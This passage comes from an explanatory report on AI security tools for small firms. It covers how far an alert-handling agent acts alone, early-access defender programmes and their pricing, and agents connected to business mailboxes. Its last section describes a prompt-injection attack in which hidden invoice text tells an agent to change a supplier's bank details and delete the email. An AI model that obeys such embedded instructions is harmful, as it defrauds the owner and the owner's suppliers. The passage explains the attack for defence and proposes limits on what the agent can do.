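The owner does not know what a session is or what "contain" will switch off. Pressing it may delay the wages the bookkeeper meant to finish that evening, but dismissing the alert may give a thief the whole weekend to write to customers. The agent has done in seconds what might take an analyst half an hour, but the owner still has to make the remaining decision without being able to judge it.

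The owner could nearly settle the matter by ringing the bookkeeper and asking whether she is in Lisbon and whether she made the rule. An agent built for firms like this one would ask the owner those questions rather than technical ones, and could sign every device out of the mailbox while it waits for the answer. A provider with a technician on call on Friday evening would be better still, and AI may make that cheaper by letting one technician look after more customers.

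Most of these tools are designed for organisations with a security team. No independent trial of AI alert handling at organisations without security staff seems to have been published in 2025 or 2026, so nobody can say how often an AI agent would handle alerts correctly at a six-person firm.

### How much an agent should do alone

How freely an agent should act depends on what its mistakes cost. If an automatic response prevented half of the tile company's expected losses, as MFA did in the earlier calculation, it would be worth £40 a year, or £240 with the customer's losses included. That value limits how many false alarms the firm can afford, with staff time again at £20 an hour.

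| Automatic action | Cost of one false alarm | Affordable false alarms, firm's loss only | Affordable false alarms, customer's loss included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign out all the bookkeeper's devices | 5 minutes, or £1.67 | 24 a year | 144 a year |
| Lock her mailbox for four hours | £80 | 1 every two years | 3 a year |
| Disconnect all six computers for a day | £960 | 1 every 24 years | 1 every four years |

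The figures are illustrative, and disconnecting every computer would stop some attacks that a forced sign-out would not. Still, the differences are so large that an agent should sign people out freely, lock an account only on strong evidence, and leave a general shutdown to a person. A person should also decide whether to delete files or wipe a laptop, because those actions are hard to undo. The NCSC's worry about defenders who cause their own outages applies mainly to these more disruptive actions. Attackers could also trigger them deliberately, by staging suspicious logins until the agent locks everyone out.

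Agents that repair code raise a similar problem. Anthropic's *Claude Security* scans a customer's code and proposes a patch for each flaw, but a person must approve every patch before it takes effect. Approval is needed because some suggestions are bad, like the one curl received. A firm with no programmer cannot judge the patches. The tile company also has hardly any code of its own, so it would gain more if the developer of its booking plug-in used such a tool and the website installed the patched version automatically.

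### Who got the strongest models, and at what price

The AI companies released their strongest models for security work to selected defenders first. The Linux Foundation's *Introducing Project Glasswing* lists Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and the foundation itself, which supports open-source projects, among the launch partners. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in credits for using the model and gave $4 million to open-source organisations. In June it admitted about 150 more organisations. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that a major attack on most of these could affect more than 100 million people, far more than an attack on a town or small software company would affect.

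In *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026), OpenAI promises $1 billion in subsidised access, training and technical help over about six months. The programme gives priority to water and electricity companies, and also lists state and local governments, community banks, non-profits and open-source maintainers. About 2,000 organisations and workspaces, including security companies and police forces, already had access under earlier rules. A trial with the information-sharing centre MS-ISAC adds training and hands-on help for local governments and water systems, but OpenAI has not disclosed how many will take part, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI is putting $1 billion behind Daybreak*.

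| Programme (2026) | Who could use it | Price | Use to a six-person firm or a small town |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project Glasswing, from April | About 200 selected organisations | $25 per million tokens read and $125 per million written, beyond the credits | Only through the software they use |
| Claude Security with Mythos 5, from August | Customers on Anthropic's Enterprise plan | Normal usage charges | Little, unless they write software |
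| Daybreak for Frontline Defenders, from September | Essential services, local governments, non-profits, maintainers | Subsidised | A town can apply; ordinary small firms are not on the list |
| OpenAI's agreement with the US government, from September | Federal, state, local and tribal governments | No licence fee, half-price usage | Cheaper general AI tools for a town |
| OSS Scanner, from October | Established, security-critical open-source projects | Free | Only through the software they use |

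A token is a piece of text, on average a little shorter than a word. If an agent read two million tokens of a town's settings and logs and wrote a 100,000-token report, the Glasswing price would be $62.50, far less than a technician would charge to carry out the recommendations. Under the offer described in *Expanding AI access and cyber defense* (2026), OpenAI waives a licence fee that is normally $15 per user a month, which would save a town with 40 users $7,200 a year. Axios' *OpenAI launches plan to protect critical infrastructure from AI cyberattacks* (2026) lists budget, manpower and time among the things such bodies have long lacked, and a discount helps only with the budget.

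Maintainers benefited unevenly. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* page describes the service as built for projects that can already keep up with reports of serious flaws, which excludes the most overworked maintainers. In August the company added a $35 million fund for open-source security, but again in credits. According to *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026), Anthropic plans to spend part of the fund on patching and automating repairs. This may relieve volunteers, but credits do not pay them for their time. Neither company seems to have published how many small towns, charities or volunteer projects have fixed anything with its help.

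### Whether defenders should get strong models first

The case for giving suppliers a head start is that they can fix flaws before attackers get a comparable model. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months, and feared that some would release them without safeguards. A flaw that Microsoft fixes before then is closed on every Windows computer that installs the update, so attackers will have fewer flaws left to use. Releasing the model to everyone at once would have let criminals start searching for flaws on the same day as the suppliers.

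Critics object that this favours large firms, while criminals use cheap open models to attack everyone else. The objection is only partly right, because the tile company runs its business on those firms' software and benefits when they secure it. But its booking plug-in, a clinic's scanner and a council's planning program come from small suppliers that no early-access programme chose. An attacker can already use an open model to look for flaws in the plug-in's code, and its developers may have nothing better than the same model to defend it.

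OpenAI has argued for wider access. Its action plan opposes both confining strong models "to a small number of selected organizations" and releasing them without restrictions. Gold, reporting for CNN, contrasts OpenAI's offer of access to vetted governments at every level with Anthropic's tighter control. Wider access is also risky, because a criminal needs to steal only one approved user's login to use the model. In August Anthropic moved towards a middle course, in which security companies build Mythos 5 into their products. Customers receive only the results, such as patches or alerts, and cannot ask the model for an attack. That would suit small organisations best, because a managed service provider could use the product for them.

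A head start is wasted if fixes arrive too late, whoever has the model. Between 8 September and 2 November, by VulnCheck's count, Anthropic added nearly 12,000 findings to its total and marked 15 more as fixed. Duplicates rose from 2 to 1,670. VulnCheck had warned that the longer findings remain unresolved, the more likely someone else is to find the same flaws, and that person could be a criminal. Patrick Garrity, who wrote the analysis, also points out that attackers have exploited only two of the 442 published flaws, and doubts that the flaws were as dangerous as Anthropic implied. Exploitation would also be rare if the flaws had been fixed first, so the low number does not settle how dangerous they were. Paying people to check and repair flaws would help under either company's approach.

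### When a small firm connects its own AI agent

Small firms are also starting to use AI agents for ordinary office work, and an agent with access to a mailbox or an accounting program gives attackers a new way in. In DSIT's survey, 31% of businesses were using AI, adopting it or considering it. Only 24% of those had any practices for managing its security risks, though some of the rest were only considering AI and had nothing to manage yet.

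Suppose a business owner connects an AI agent to the company's mailbox and accounts so that it can file invoices. A thief emails an invoice with white text on a white background, invisible to people, instructing the agent to replace a supplier's bank details with his own and then delete the email. The agent may obey because a language model receives its owner's instructions and the email's contents as one stream of text, and can mistake one for the other. This attack is called prompt injection.

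Most of the basic measures do not help here. The agent is already logged in with the owner's permission, so the thief does not have to get past MFA or passkeys. He can send email from his own domain with valid records, so it passes DMARC. The payment check still works if a person rings the supplier about every change of bank details, but not if the owner lets the agent make payments by itself.

The owner can limit the damage by giving the agent only the access its job needs. An agent that files invoices needs to read them and enter amounts, but not to change payees, send email or use an administrator account. It can prepare payments for a person to approve. Her login to the AI service also needs a passkey, because a thief who takes it over gets the agent's access to every account she has connected. If she stops using the agent, she should withdraw its access in the mail service's settings,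 since deleting the app may leave the permission in place.

All this is a lot to expect of someone who may not know where to turn on MFA. Large companies can get identity controls that limit what each agent can access, such as those in Microsoft's *July 2026 SFI progress report* (2026). Suppliers of agents for small firms could build these limits into the product, so that a new agent cannot change bank details or send money until the owner allows it.
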